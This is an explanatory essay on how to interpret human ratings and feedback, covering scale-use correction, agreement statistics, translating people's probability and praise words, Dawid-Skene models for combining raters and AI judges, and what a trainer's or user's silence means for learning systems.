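The correction has a much larger effect on the measured inequality of well-being. The variance of life satisfaction falls from 662 to 274, and for each of the four main well-being questions it falls by more than half. But about four-fifths of this reduction comes from removing random response error, and only one-fifth from scale use. The size of the error is a rough estimate, because the researchers had to assume it was the same for well-being questions as for calibration questions.

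As a check, respondents rated their height on the slider and, elsewhere in the survey, gave it in feet and inches. If both answers measured height perfectly, the standardised slope between them would be 1. Correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. This supports the method, although part of the rise must come from removing random error, because the corrected slope uses a standard deviation that excludes that error.

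The calibration questions may not mean the same thing to everyone. Respondents who read about a person with a poor memory may imagine the rest of that person's life as like their own, as the survey told them to. Happy respondents would then rate the situation higher because they are happy, and the correction would subtract some of their real happiness. Consistent with this, respondents' average well-being ratings correlated at 0.39 with their average ratings of the described situations, but at only 0.12 with their ratings of circles, lines and shapes. But the same pattern would appear if people use the slider more similarly for two questions about life than for a question about life and one about a circle.

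The correction is also incomplete. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. People's scales change over time, too. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, 89% of the variance in stretches had persisted but only 55% of the variance in shifts.

In the Unjournal's evaluation of *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, two reviewers praised the method but questioned how widely the evidence applies. Prati pointed out that large surveys have little room for extra questions, and that nobody yet knows how well the correction works with two or three calibration questions instead of 18. The researchers replied that they would consider this in a revision, which will include data from a large representative sample. Kaiser, the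 other reviewer, wanted more diverse and reliable samples. In *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Kaiser, 2026), he notes that the correction changes regression coefficients only modestly, which would be reassuring for well-being research if it held elsewhere. But he asks whether it holds in other cultures and in standard surveys, and one American sample is not enough to tell. Scale use could differ more between countries than between married and unmarried Americans.

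### Agreement statistics mislead

People who collect ratings often measure agreement to check whether they can treat their raters as interchangeable. The simplest measure is the share of items to which two raters give the same score, but this share is high whenever the same score makes up most of both raters' ratings, as it does for B and Max.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the raters' agreement with what their base rates would produce by chance:

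kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. When two raters agree on 85% of items, kappa is 0.70 if each gives the top score half the time, but only 0.17 if each gives it 90% of the time.

Kappa also changes with the share of items that are good, even if the raters are just as accurate as before. Suppose that two raters each judge 90% of good items and 90% of bad items correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of items whatever share is good. But kappa is 0.64 if half the items are good and 0.25 if 95% are. A company that improved its product could therefore see kappa fall and blame its raters.

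Different thresholds also lower kappa. Raters A and B tell good items from bad about equally well, but kappa between them is only 0.06. Even if A had praised every item that B praised, kappa would have been below 0.10, because A praises half of all items and B praises one in twenty.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, found a skewed pattern of this kind in an OpenAI dataset. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles, most of them written by AI models, from 1 to 7. Where at least two people had rated the same summary, they gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.50. For coverage of the article's content, exact agreement was much lower, but kappa was almost the same, at 0.48. They attribute the low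 kappas to skew, since most raters seldom used the lower scores and many often gave a 7. They add that the summaries may really have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart. Kappa alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Neither measure can detect an error that both raters share. Two equally lenient raters may agree on every item and both score each one a point too high. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* argues more broadly that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of rater inaccuracy.

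### When pooling does little harm

If one panel rates every item, severity cannot affect the ranking. In the study of creative decisions, the same four people scored every submission. If one submission had gone only to the strictest rater and another only to the most lenient, the first would have needed to be more than 2.3 points better to rank higher. Raters who use a wide scale can still dominate a single panel's ranking, and the panel can only rate as many items as each member has time to read.

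With larger numbers of items, pooling is fairly safe if raters are assigned at random and each item gets many of them. Both conditions are necessary. Random assignment with three raters per item gave the wrong order 27% of the time in the example above. If a magazine sends all its crime fiction to its strictest readers, adding more strict readers will make the scores for crime fiction more precise without making them fairer.

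Random assignment also helps in experiments that use ratings to measure a treatment's effect, because people with different scales end up in both groups. Benjamin and colleagues give two reasons why this may not be enough. The treatment may change how people use the scale, as therapy might if it taught patients to describe their moods in more moderate terms. The estimated effect will also be wrong if people with a wide scale respond to the treatment more or less strongly than others.

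Training can reduce the differences between raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in the large pools of raters who score school examinations. Some of these raters are inconsistent, but most apply the scoring guide in the same way, so their errors do not push scores in one direction.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) reports on 1,329 such raters, who scored short written answers from American pupils on a scale from 0 to 2. To qualify, a rater had to match the experts' score on at least seven out of ten answers and come within one point on the rest. The scoring system then mixed answers that experts had already scored into the raters' normal work without identifying them. Across 644,670 of these checks, the raters' scores differed from the experts' by 0.15 points on average. Accuracy varied relatively little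 between raters and considerably more between answers, some of which were harder to score. But the study measured the size of each error, not its direction, so a rater who was often a point too high would look the same as one who was equally often a point too low.

Measurement Incorporated, the scoring company that employs that study's author, also checked whether its raters had become stricter or more lenient from one round of tests to the next. It found some drift in the scoring of English answers but estimated that the cumulative effect on pupils' results was less than one point, on tests whose scores span 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the result is plausible for raters supervised so closely.

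AI developers often hire raters from crowdsourcing sites or for short projects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that these pools may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters can noticeably affect the data. Many of the summaries in the OpenAI dataset had only one rater. Correcting for raters' severity and centrality changed which models ranked highest.

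## How can one person's words be translated into another's?

The corrections for severity and stretch assume that everyone answers on the same scale, but people who give feedback in words may not share a vocabulary. If one reader's highest praise is "great" and another's is "life-changing", an editor has to work out how their words correspond. Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with words for probability, such as "likely" and "almost certain", because they can check those words against known chances.

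### Words for probability

A probability word covers a range of values and fits some better than others. Psychologists describe this with a *membership function*, which scores each probability from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). For one person, "likely" might score 0 at a probability of 40%, 1 at 70% and 0.5 at 90%. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (1986), Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues measured these functions with spinners, discs with a coloured area and a pointer. They asked people which of two spinners a word described better, and by how much. The resulting functions predicted which of two words the same people would choose to describe a given spinner. The functions differed a lot between people, but the differences were stable.

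A person's *lexicon* is the set of words they use for a judgement, ordered from weakest to strongest. In 2005 the psychologists Mandeep Dhami and Thomas Wallsten asked 29 students at the University of Maryland to choose seven probability phrases they would normally use and rank them. The students chose 102 distinct phrases, 64 of which appeared in only one lexicon. Of the 38 phrases that two or more students chose, 25 varied in rank between lexicons. All 14 students who used "fifty-fifty chance" put it in the middle, but "almost certain" ranked anywhere from third to sixth out of seven.

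The students then applied their phrases to 100 spinners, with red areas ranging from none of the disc to all of it, and to 100 possible real events, such as scientists finding a cure for AIDS within five years. Because the true probabilities of these events are unknown, each student later estimated them numerically. This gave Dhami and Wallsten two distributions of probabilities for each student's phrase, one from the spinners and one from the student's own estimates. The two differed significantly for only 28 of the 203 phrases, although phrases tended to cover a slightly wider range for events.

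Dhami and Wallsten measured how similar two people's phrases were in meaning by comparing the phrases' distributions. The similarity score was 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so identical distributions scored 1 and distributions that didn't overlap scored 0. They then tried to predict this score from the difference in the phrases' ranks, the distance between the peaks of their membership functions, and the overlap of those functions. For each phrase, they ordered another student's seven phrases by similarity to it and correlated that order with each predictor. Difference in rank did best, with an average correlation of 0.64 for both spinners and events. The two predictors based on membership functions had correlations between 0.54 and 0.59.

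On this evidence, a translator who knows only the order of each person's phrases does better than one who has measured their membership functions. Dhami and Wallsten conclude that people divide the probability scale in much the same way and differ mainly in the phrases they attach to each part. They suggest that membership functions did worse because people also differ in how they use the response scale when rating how well a phrase fits a probability.

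Their table of average similarities appears to hold distances instead. It gives values of 0.30 to 0.50 for phrases of equal rank and 0.54 to 0.88 for phrases one rank apart. If these were similarities, phrases would become more alike as their ranks moved apart, contrary to the text. The values make sense as distances, but they also show that phrases of equal rank are far from equal in meaning. A distance of 0.4 means that, for some probability, the share of a phrase's uses that fall below it differs by 40 percentage points between the two students. Some of this difference may be due to chance, since a student applied each phrase to only about 14 spinners on average.

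The design also favoured rank, because the students picked their phrases from menus beside a scale from 0% to 100%. The scale had seven equally spaced slots, so everyone's third phrase stood next to about 33%. Phrases of equal rank therefore had roughly equal positions on the scale before the test began. Rank might do worse with lists that people draw up freely, because one person may have five words for high probabilities and another only two. Little public data exists that would settle this. Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the open datasets are small and typically record what number people assign to a phrase, not which of two phrases they consider stronger.

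### Lexicons of different sizes

If one person uses five phrases for probability and another uses eleven, their phrases can't be matched one-to-one by rank. *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (Budescu and Karelitz, 2003) combines results from four experiments with 128 students, whose lexicons had 5 to 11 phrases. *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"* (Karelitz and Budescu, 2004) tested several ways of converting one person's phrases into another's, and all of them reduced communication errors.

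The students scored how well each of their phrases fitted eleven probabilities from 0 to 1. The researchers translated a speaker's phrase into the phrase from the listener's lexicon that had the most similar membership function. They measured similarity either by the area between the two curves or by the distance between their peaks. If several phrases were equally similar, all counted as valid translations, and a translator who needed a single answer could choose one at random.

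To test the translations, the researchers had both people judge how likely a dart was to hit the shaded part of a target. A translation succeeded if it gave the phrase that the listener had chosen for the same target. Without translation, two people used the same phrase for a target only 4% to 6% of the time. Translation raised agreement to between 19% and 35%, depending on the experiment and the measure of similarity. When the students gave numbers instead, in steps of five percentage points, they agreed 29% to 40% of the time. One experiment translated between languages, and the method did as well there as in any of the others.

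Exact agreement is a strict test because a translation that is one word off counts as a failure. Students who gave several targets the same number used an average of 1.81 different phrases for them, so even a perfect translator could not reach 100%. The comparison with numbers favors the translations, though, because two people are less likely to pick the same number out of 21 than a translation is to match the right phrase out of 5 to 11.

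Numerical probabilities need some translation too. Budescu and Karelitz modelled a person's stated odds as the true odds raised to a power. A person with a power of 1 is accurate, and a lower power makes their answers too close to 50%. Half of the students had a power between 0.55 and 0.98. Somebody with a power of 0.7 would say 82% when the true probability was 90%, and a listener who knew their power could convert the 82% back to 90%.

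### Translating praise by rank or by frequency

Words of praise have an order and a frequency, even though praise has no scale from 0 to 1 on which to draw membership functions. Suppose Nora calls 60% of films "fine", 30% "good" and 10% "great", while Leo calls 20% "good", 50% "amazing" and 30% "life-changing".

Translation by rank matches one person's lowest word with the other's lowest, middle with middle and highest with highest. Translation by frequency ranks each person's films from worst to best and matches words that cover the same part of the ranking. Some recommender systems compare users' star ratings this way. For example, Nora calls the bottom 60% of her films "fine", while Leo calls his bottom 20% "good" and the next 50% "amazing". A third of Nora's "fine" range therefore translates to Leo's "good" and two-thirds to his "amazing".

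| Nora's word | Share of her films | Leo's word, by rank | Leo's word, by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 60% | good | amazing (two-thirds) or good (one-third) |
| good | 30% | amazing | life-changing (two-thirds) or amazing (one-third) |
| great | 10% | life-changing | life-changing |

The two methods disagree about "fine" and "good", and they also disagree when translating Leo's words into Nora's. Matching by rank translates Leo's "life-changing" as "great". Matching by frequency most often translates it as "good", because Leo calls three films in ten life-changing and Nora calls only one in ten great.

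Translation by frequency, like any comparison of base rates, is right only if Nora and Leo see equally good films. If Leo watches only films his friends recommend, translation by rank may be better. But a single rarely used word can change a translation by rank, while barely affecting one by frequency. Suppose Leo has a fourth word, "okay", which he uses for one film in a hundred. Counting from the bottom, Nora's "fine" now means "okay" instead of "good", and her "great" means "amazing" instead of "life-changing".

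Films that both people have rated can show which translation is better. If Nora and Leo had rated the same hundred films and ranked them in the same order, translating by frequency would be exact. Real raters disagree about the order, so some of Nora's "great" films will be only "good" to Leo. A translator therefore has to separate differences in vocabulary from mistakes and differences in taste.

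### A dictionary learned from shared items

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates what each rater's words mean from items that several raters have judged. They developed it to establish patients' state of health from the patients' records. The model assumes that each item belongs to one of a few true categories, which nobody observes. Each rater has a table that gives the probability that they will use each word for an item in each true category. The table works as a dictionary for that rater, and raters don't have to use the same words.

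Suppose Nora, Leo and some friends have rated many of the same films, half of them strong and half weak. The model might produce these tables for Nora and Leo, which match the frequencies above.

| Word | Probability for a strong film | Probability for a weak film | Chance that the film is strong, given the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora: fine | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| Nora: good | 51% | 9% | 85% |
| Nora: great | 19% | 1% | 95% |
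| Leo: good | 4% | 36% | 10% |
| Leo: amazing | 46% | 54% | 46% |
| Leo: life-changing | 50% | 10% | 83% |

Leo's "life-changing" is about as good a sign as Nora's "good". His "amazing" means almost nothing, since he uses it for weak films slightly more often than for strong ones. Some words have no counterpart, such as Nora's "great", which is more convincing than any of Leo's praise, and Leo's "good", which is more damning than any of Nora's words.

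If Nora and Leo both call a film "good", someone who pools their words will see agreement that it is good. Under the model, the chance that the film is strong is

(0.5 × 0.51 × 0.04) / (0.5 × 0.51 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.36) = 39%

where the 0.5s are the shares of strong and weak films. If Nora says "good" and Leo says "life-changing", the chance is 97%.

At the start nobody knows either the tables or which films are strong. The model estimates both with a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between them:

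1. Make a first guess at the probability that each film is strong. If everybody uses the same words, the share of votes will do. If they don't, a translation by rank can supply the guess.
2. Estimate each rater's table by counting how often the rater uses each word for strong and for weak films. A film with a 39% chance of being strong counts as 0.39 of a strong film and 0.61 of a weak one. Estimate the overall share of strong films in the same way.
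3. Use the new tables to recalculate the probability that each film is strong, as in the formula above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure gives more influence to raters whose words fit the emerging consensus, which improves the consensus. It usually needs at least three raters per item. With two raters who each answer yes or no, the data provide three independent numbers (the shares of three of the four possible answer pairs), but the model has five unknowns. With three raters, the data provide seven independent numbers and the model has seven unknowns.

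Such models can also get the categories backwards. Han and colleagues explain that the models usually have two solutions, one in which the raters are mostly right and another in which the categories are swapped and the raters are mostly wrong. Both fit the data, so Han and colleagues rule out the second by assuming that no rater is adversarial. That assumption would be wrong if one of the raters had misread the scale.

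Another weakness of the model is that it assumes raters make their mistakes independently once the true category is fixed. If Leo rated films under two names, the model would count his "life-changing" twice, raising its estimate of the chance that the film is strong from 83% to 96%. Difficult items can cause a similar problem, because many raters get them wrong together. Han and colleagues therefore give each item its own difficulty, which lowers every rater's chance of judging it correctly. In their model, a rater who is right about 90% of items of average difficulty might be right about only 77% of harder ones.

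They also advise people who train a classifier on such data to keep the probabilities. A film with a 39% chance of being strong should count partly as a strong example and partly as a weak one. Labelling it weak because that category is more probable discards the uncertainty.

Researchers now use the model to combine verdicts from AI judges, which are language models that grade texts or other models' answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests it when at least three raters differ in reliability and agree only modestly (kappa below 0.6). A rater in that paper can be a language model or one version of a prompt. Two prompts to the same language model probably produce many of the same mistakes, so the assumption of independence is doubtful here. *AGORA* (2026), which deals with AI judges on small evaluation sets, also includes a version of the model.

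*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the model to find verdicts that are likely to be wrong. It fits the tables to the judges' yes/no verdicts and ranks items by the entropy that remains after accounting for the tables. Two items with the same split of votes can therefore differ in risk if different judges cast the votes. When estimating the tables, the method adds 0.5 to every count so that no probability is exactly zero. Otherwise, if Leo had never called a strong film "good", a single "good" from him would make the model treat a film as certainly weak, regardless of the other judges' verdicts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* also mentions a 2024 Bayesian variant of the model for calibrating AI evaluators and CARE, a related 2026 method that its developers compared with the original.

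### How listeners learn a speaker's words

People build dictionaries like these in ordinary conversation. In *Linguistic Variability and Adaptation in Quantifier Meanings*, Yildirim, Degen and colleagues ran four experiments exposing people to different uses of "some" and "many". In later work by the same group, participants heard speakers describe candies with sentences such as "Some of the candies are green". The speakers differed in whether they called the same quantity "some" or "many". Afterwards, participants expected each speaker to keep using the words as that speaker had before.

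Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you’re probably going to say*, asked what a listener learns. It could be the speaker's lexicon, meaning the range of probabilities that each word covers, or the speaker's preferences among words. Suppose a speaker considers "probably" correct above 75% and "almost certainly" correct above 95%. If he says it will probably snow, the listener can infer a chance between 75% and 95%, because above 95% he would have used the stronger phrase. But if he has the same lexicon and avoids "almost certainly" because he dislikes it, his "probably" could mean anything from 75% to 100%.

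In the experiments, a girl asks for a gumball of a certain colour from a machine she can't see into, and a man tells her how likely she is to get one. In the first experiment, 420 people recruited online saw machines with different proportions of that colour. They divided 100 points between two sentences the man might say and "something else". People differed in what they expected him to say, and their ratings also depended on which two sentences they were shown. They rated "You might get a blue one" highly over a wider range of proportions when the alternative was "You'll get a blue one" than when it was "You'll probably get a blue one".

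Other participants then heard a speaker whose wording was either unusually cautious or unusually confident. After a short exposure, they changed both what they expected him to say and how they interpreted what he said. Schuster and Degen compared three computer models of this learning, in which listeners updated their beliefs about the speaker's lexicon, his preferences, or both. The model that updated both fitted best. *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* found that listeners can also form separate expectations for several speakers.

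If Nora finds "great" gushing and never writes it, her "good" covers the best films as well as the good ones, and a reader who takes it as her second-highest grade will underrate the best ones. A rating form that offers her only "fine" and "great" has a similar effect, because she has to put the films she would have called "good" under one of the two. A dictionary learned from that form will not fit the words she chooses freely.

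### Raters who choose their own scales

Developers can sometimes learn from raters without translating their scales. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, trained reward models on ratings from eight people who had designed their own scales. The raters watched short clips of simulated robots, either an arm reaching for a target or a one-legged robot hopping. They could use any number of grades from two up, and could add a lower grade if a clip was worse than anything they had seen before. Their final scales had between 4 and 12 grades.

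In each training step, the method takes one clip from every grade that the rater used. The reward model scores these clips, and the method ranks them by score. Training minimises the average squared difference between each clip's grade and its predicted rank. If three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Only the order of the grades matters, so the reward model can score two clips in the same grade very differently, and the raters don't need to space their grades evenly. An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, sets the boundaries between grades in advance and pushes the scores of all clips in a grade towards the middle of its band.

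Kharyal and colleagues trained robots on reward models from both methods, using 100 ratings from each person, and scored the robots by the simulator's measure of success, where higher is better. The arm averaged −28 with the new method and −45 with the earlier one. The hopping robot averaged 1,410 with the new method and 724 with the earlier one. The new method did only slightly worse with these human ratings than with simulated ratings that followed the simulator's measure exactly.

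The researchers trained a separate reward model for each rater, so they never had to decide whether one person's 3 meant the same as another's 7. All the raters had read the same guidance on good and bad behaviour, for example that several hops in a row are better than one, so they probably differed more in how they used the scale than in what they wanted the robot to do. A developer who wants one reward model for many users can't assume the same of those users.

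The method also gives rare grades a lot of influence. Every training step includes a clip from each grade, so if a rater used a grade for only one clip, as some did, that clip appears in every step, while each clip in a common grade appears in only some of them. This makes good use of a rare grade if the rater chose it carefully, but if the rater pressed the wrong key, the mistake enters every comparison.

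### Why praise is harder to translate than probability

Dhami and Wallsten point out that probability suits translation because everyone understands its endpoints, impossible and certain, in the same way and judges a spinner's chances in much the same way. A researcher can therefore compare what "likely" means to two people by asking both about the same spinner. Dhami and Wallsten doubt that their method carries over directly even to words for quantity or distance, such as "many" or "far", because those scales have a zero that everyone accepts but usually no second fixed point to set the size of a unit.

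Praise has even fewer fixed reference points. No film is so good that a better one is impossible, and people don't agree on what a film of zero quality would be. Praise also has no equivalent of the spinner, because there is no object whose quality everybody perceives in the same way. As with the restaurant ratings, a translator can't tell from the words alone whether Leo likes a film more than Nora does or just uses stronger words.

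Probability words present the same difficulty when people disagree about the facts. Budescu and Karelitz give the example of anti-smoking activists and tobacco lobbyists who read a new study on second-hand smoke. The two groups will give different probabilities that second-hand smoke does serious harm, and translating their words won't remove that disagreement. But a researcher can learn how each group uses probability words by asking about darts and spinners, where the groups have no reason to disagree, and then translate their statements about smoking, leaving only their differences of opinion.

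For films, a translator has only the order of each person's words, how often they use each one, and the films that several people have rated. Dawid and Skene's model uses this information well, but the categories it treats as true are the ones that best explain the raters' agreement. If most raters are impressed by expensive special effects, the category labelled "strong" may actually be a category of expensive films. The model would also translate Leo's "life-changing" as Nora's "good" whether he exaggerates or enjoys films more than she does.

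## What does it mean when a rater says nothing?

Nora and Leo chose a word for every film, but most people comment on only some of what they see, so a dictionary of their feedback also needs an entry for silence. Suppose an editor hears nothing about a new story from two of her readers, Ida and Paul. Ida usually sends a note when she likes a story and otherwise doesn't bother, so her silence is mild criticism. Paul writes only to complain, so his silence is mild approval. Like any other signal, silence is informative to the extent that the rater gives it more often for good items than for bad ones, or the reverse.

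### Trainers who withhold feedback

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). They studied people who train a simulated agent by rewarding or punishing its actions. Many earlier methods treated a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, and either ignored silence or counted it as zero.

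In the model of Loftin and colleagues, the trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks it was correct, she says nothing with probability μ⁺ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it was incorrect, she says nothing with probability μ⁻ and otherwise gives a punishment. Her three possible responses therefore have the following probabilities.

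| Response | If the action is correct | If the action is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

A *reward-focused* trainer, like Ida, rewards most correct actions and mostly ignores incorrect ones. A *punishment-focused* trainer, like Paul, punishes most incorrect actions and mostly ignores correct ones. A *balanced* trainer usually responds to both, and an *inactive* trainer usually responds to neither.

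Suppose the agent can move in four directions, each equally likely to be the right one. It moves left and the trainer does nothing. Let ε be 0.05, and let a reward-focused trainer withhold 10% of rewards and 90% of punishments, which are values the researchers used in simulations. If left is correct, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. If left is incorrect, it is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. The chance that left is correct therefore falls from 25% to

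(0.25 × 0.14) / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) = 5%

For a punishment-focused trainer, who withholds 90% of rewards and 10% of punishments, the two probabilities of silence change places. The same silence then raises the chance to

(0.25 × 0.86) / (0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.14) = 67%

If the agent moves left again in the same situation and the trainer is silent again, the chance rises to 93%, assuming her mistakes are independent. With a trainer who withholds both kinds of feedback equally often, it stays at 25%.

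A reward, by contrast, raises the chance that the action was correct from 25% to 86%, whichever strategy the trainer follows. The withholding probability cancels, so a reward is always (1 − ε)/ε = 19 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. A trainer in this model who rarely gives rewards therefore doesn't have higher standards than one who gives many. Sam's "excellent" was rare because his threshold was high, but the model has no such threshold.

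The agent usually doesn't know the trainer's strategy, but it can learn it from situations where explicit feedback has already established which action is correct. Suppose the reward-focused, balanced and punishment-focused strategies are equally likely at first, and the balanced trainer withholds 10% of both kinds of feedback. If the agent then makes a move it knows to be wrong and the trainer is silent, the chance that she is reward-focused rises from 33% to 78%. Loftin and colleagues used a version that averages over all possible values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ for their experiments with people. It estimates the correct actions and the trainer's habits together, much as Dawid and Skene's procedure estimates the films' quality and the raters' tables.

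### How people trained a virtual dog

In two online studies, volunteers taught an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points on the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers called a strategy reward-focused if the person responded explicitly to more than half of the correct moves and less than half of the incorrect ones, and they defined the other strategies in the same way. They counted 125 reward-focused participants, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. A longer version of the paper, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), gives the same figures as numbers of training sessions, which is more plausible because only 105 people completed a session and one person could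 train several dogs.

These proportions depend heavily on who took part. The researchers had recruited volunteers from dog-training forums, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is a common method. When they ran the task on Mechanical Turk, 151 sessions with the dog were balanced and only 25 were reward-focused. Hardly anyone in either group was punishment-focused.

The first study compared the new method with two numeric methods, one that ignored silence and one that counted it as zero. The dog learned the correct response to all twelve positions in 53% of sessions with the new method, against 17% and 19% with the numeric ones. This result is often relevant to how a system should use rewards, but it is not evidence for interpreting silence, because the new method assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silence too. Its advantage must come from other differences,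 such as treating each reward as evidence about which action is correct instead of averaging rewards as amounts.

The second study did test the interpretation of silence, by comparing the version that assumed a balanced trainer with the version that inferred the trainer's strategy. The dog learned every response in 50% of sessions when the method inferred the strategy and in 23% when it didn't. The two versions reached half or three-quarters of the correct responses about equally fast, as expected if a method needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. Only 26 people completed training. Most had experience with dogs, so the study probably overstates the benefit for people who respond to nearly everything.

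Experiments with simulated trainers show what happens if the learner gets the strategy wrong. In a larger task, the agent had to find the right goal on a grid and avoid obstacles. It needed the following numbers of steps on average.

| Trainer's actual strategy | Method assumes the right strategy | Method infers the strategy | Method assumes a balanced strategy | Method assumes the opposite strategy |
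|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence slows learning, but misinterpreting it can prevent learning altogether. When the method assumed the right strategy, it needed about 11 explicit responses from punishment-focused trainers, compared with 51 from reward-focused trainers, because punishment-focused trainers have less to object to as the agent improves.

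The model assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, but some people changed theirs during a session. One volunteer at first rewarded every correct move and later rewarded only some, at random. At the start, this person's silence meant the dog was wrong, but by the end it was much weaker evidence of a mistake. Loftin and colleagues suggest extending the model to cover such changes.

### Thumbs that almost nobody presses

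Unlike the volunteers, who were there to teach the dog, people who use an AI assistant mostly want to finish a task, and very few rate the answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used a coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%.

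At such rates, silence about a single answer is almost no evidence that the answer was good. Suppose 80% of answers are good, and a user presses thumbs-down on 2% of the bad ones and never presses thumbs-up. If this user is silent, the chance that the answer was good rises only from 80% to 80.3%. Silence counts as approval only when the user complains fairly reliably. If this user pressed thumbs-down on 90% of the bad answers, silence would raise the chance to 98%.

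The Google developers gave about one rating for every two people over the nine weeks. With so few ratings, a company can't tell which users only complain and which only praise, so it can't interpret each user's silence as Loftin and colleagues did for the volunteers.

People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) warns product designers that users may not respond if the benefit is unclear, and may give meaningless responses if they have no choice. It suggests telling users what will happen to their feedback and who will see it. An assistant with a better feedback form could therefore collect more complaints than one that gives worse answers.

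### Correcting for who responds

If dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones, the share of thumbs-up understates quality. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to correct for this with a hierarchical model. They group conversations into topics by similarity of meaning. For each topic, the model estimates the share of good answers and the separate rates at which users respond to good and bad answers. It estimates these for all topics together, so estimates for topics with little feedback also draw on data from the others. The overall estimate weights each topic by its share of conversations instead of its share of feedback.

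Each topic provides only two useful counts, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down. Suppose users give 30 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down in 1,000 conversations. Perhaps 30% of the answers were good and users responded to 10% of all answers. But the counts would be the same if 75% were good and users responded to 4% of the good answers and 28% of the bad ones. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

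Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add a prior about how people respond. They assume that users respond to roughly 7% of good answers and about 2.5 times as often to bad ones, with wide uncertainty around both figures. In the example, a ratio of exactly 2.5 would imply that 52% of answers were good. Ratios between 1.4 and 4.6, which the researchers consider plausible, would imply between about 37% and 66%, so the prior largely determines the estimate. They suggest setting the prior from the thumbs counts on a company's dashboard, but this also requires guessing the average quality, which is what the company wants to know. They argue that a rough guess is enough because the prior is wide.

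They tested the method on simulated feedback, using answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the outputs of other models. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good. Simulated users responded to some of the answers, and did so up to ten times as often for a bad answer as for a good one on the same topic. The true share of good answers was 62%. The share of thumbs-up was 26%, and the corrected estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Versions of the model without the prior knowledge were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

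When the simulated users responded equally often to good and bad answers, the correction made the estimate less accurate: it was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain share of thumbs-up. The prior also suited the simulation unusually well, since the simulated users responded to between 2% and 12% of good answers, averaging exactly the 7% that the model assumes. Real users may behave differently, and an operator would have to check a sample of answers by hand to find out.

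The model accounts for users responding more often about programming than about poetry, but it treats everyone who asks about programming alike. It could therefore correct a company's overall score, but it wouldn't help interpret Paul's silence.

### Feedback inside conversations

A user who presses no button may still react in the next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each message that followed an answer, after separating what the developer had written from any pasted error logs. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, together over thirteen times as many as had a thumbs rating. That is about eight signals per developer instead of half of one, which might be enough to begin learning each person's habits. The researchers did not try this, though they mention that personality and stress affect what people write. Moving straight to the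 next task is a small sign of disappointment from a developer who usually thanks the assistant for a good answer, but not from most developers.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 messages and agreed with the language model's labels in 75% of cases. They agreed on 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. If these are shares of the messages the model put in each class, a quarter of the messages it labeled neutral contained feedback. Since three-quarters of all turns counted as neutral, the method may have missed more feedback than it found.

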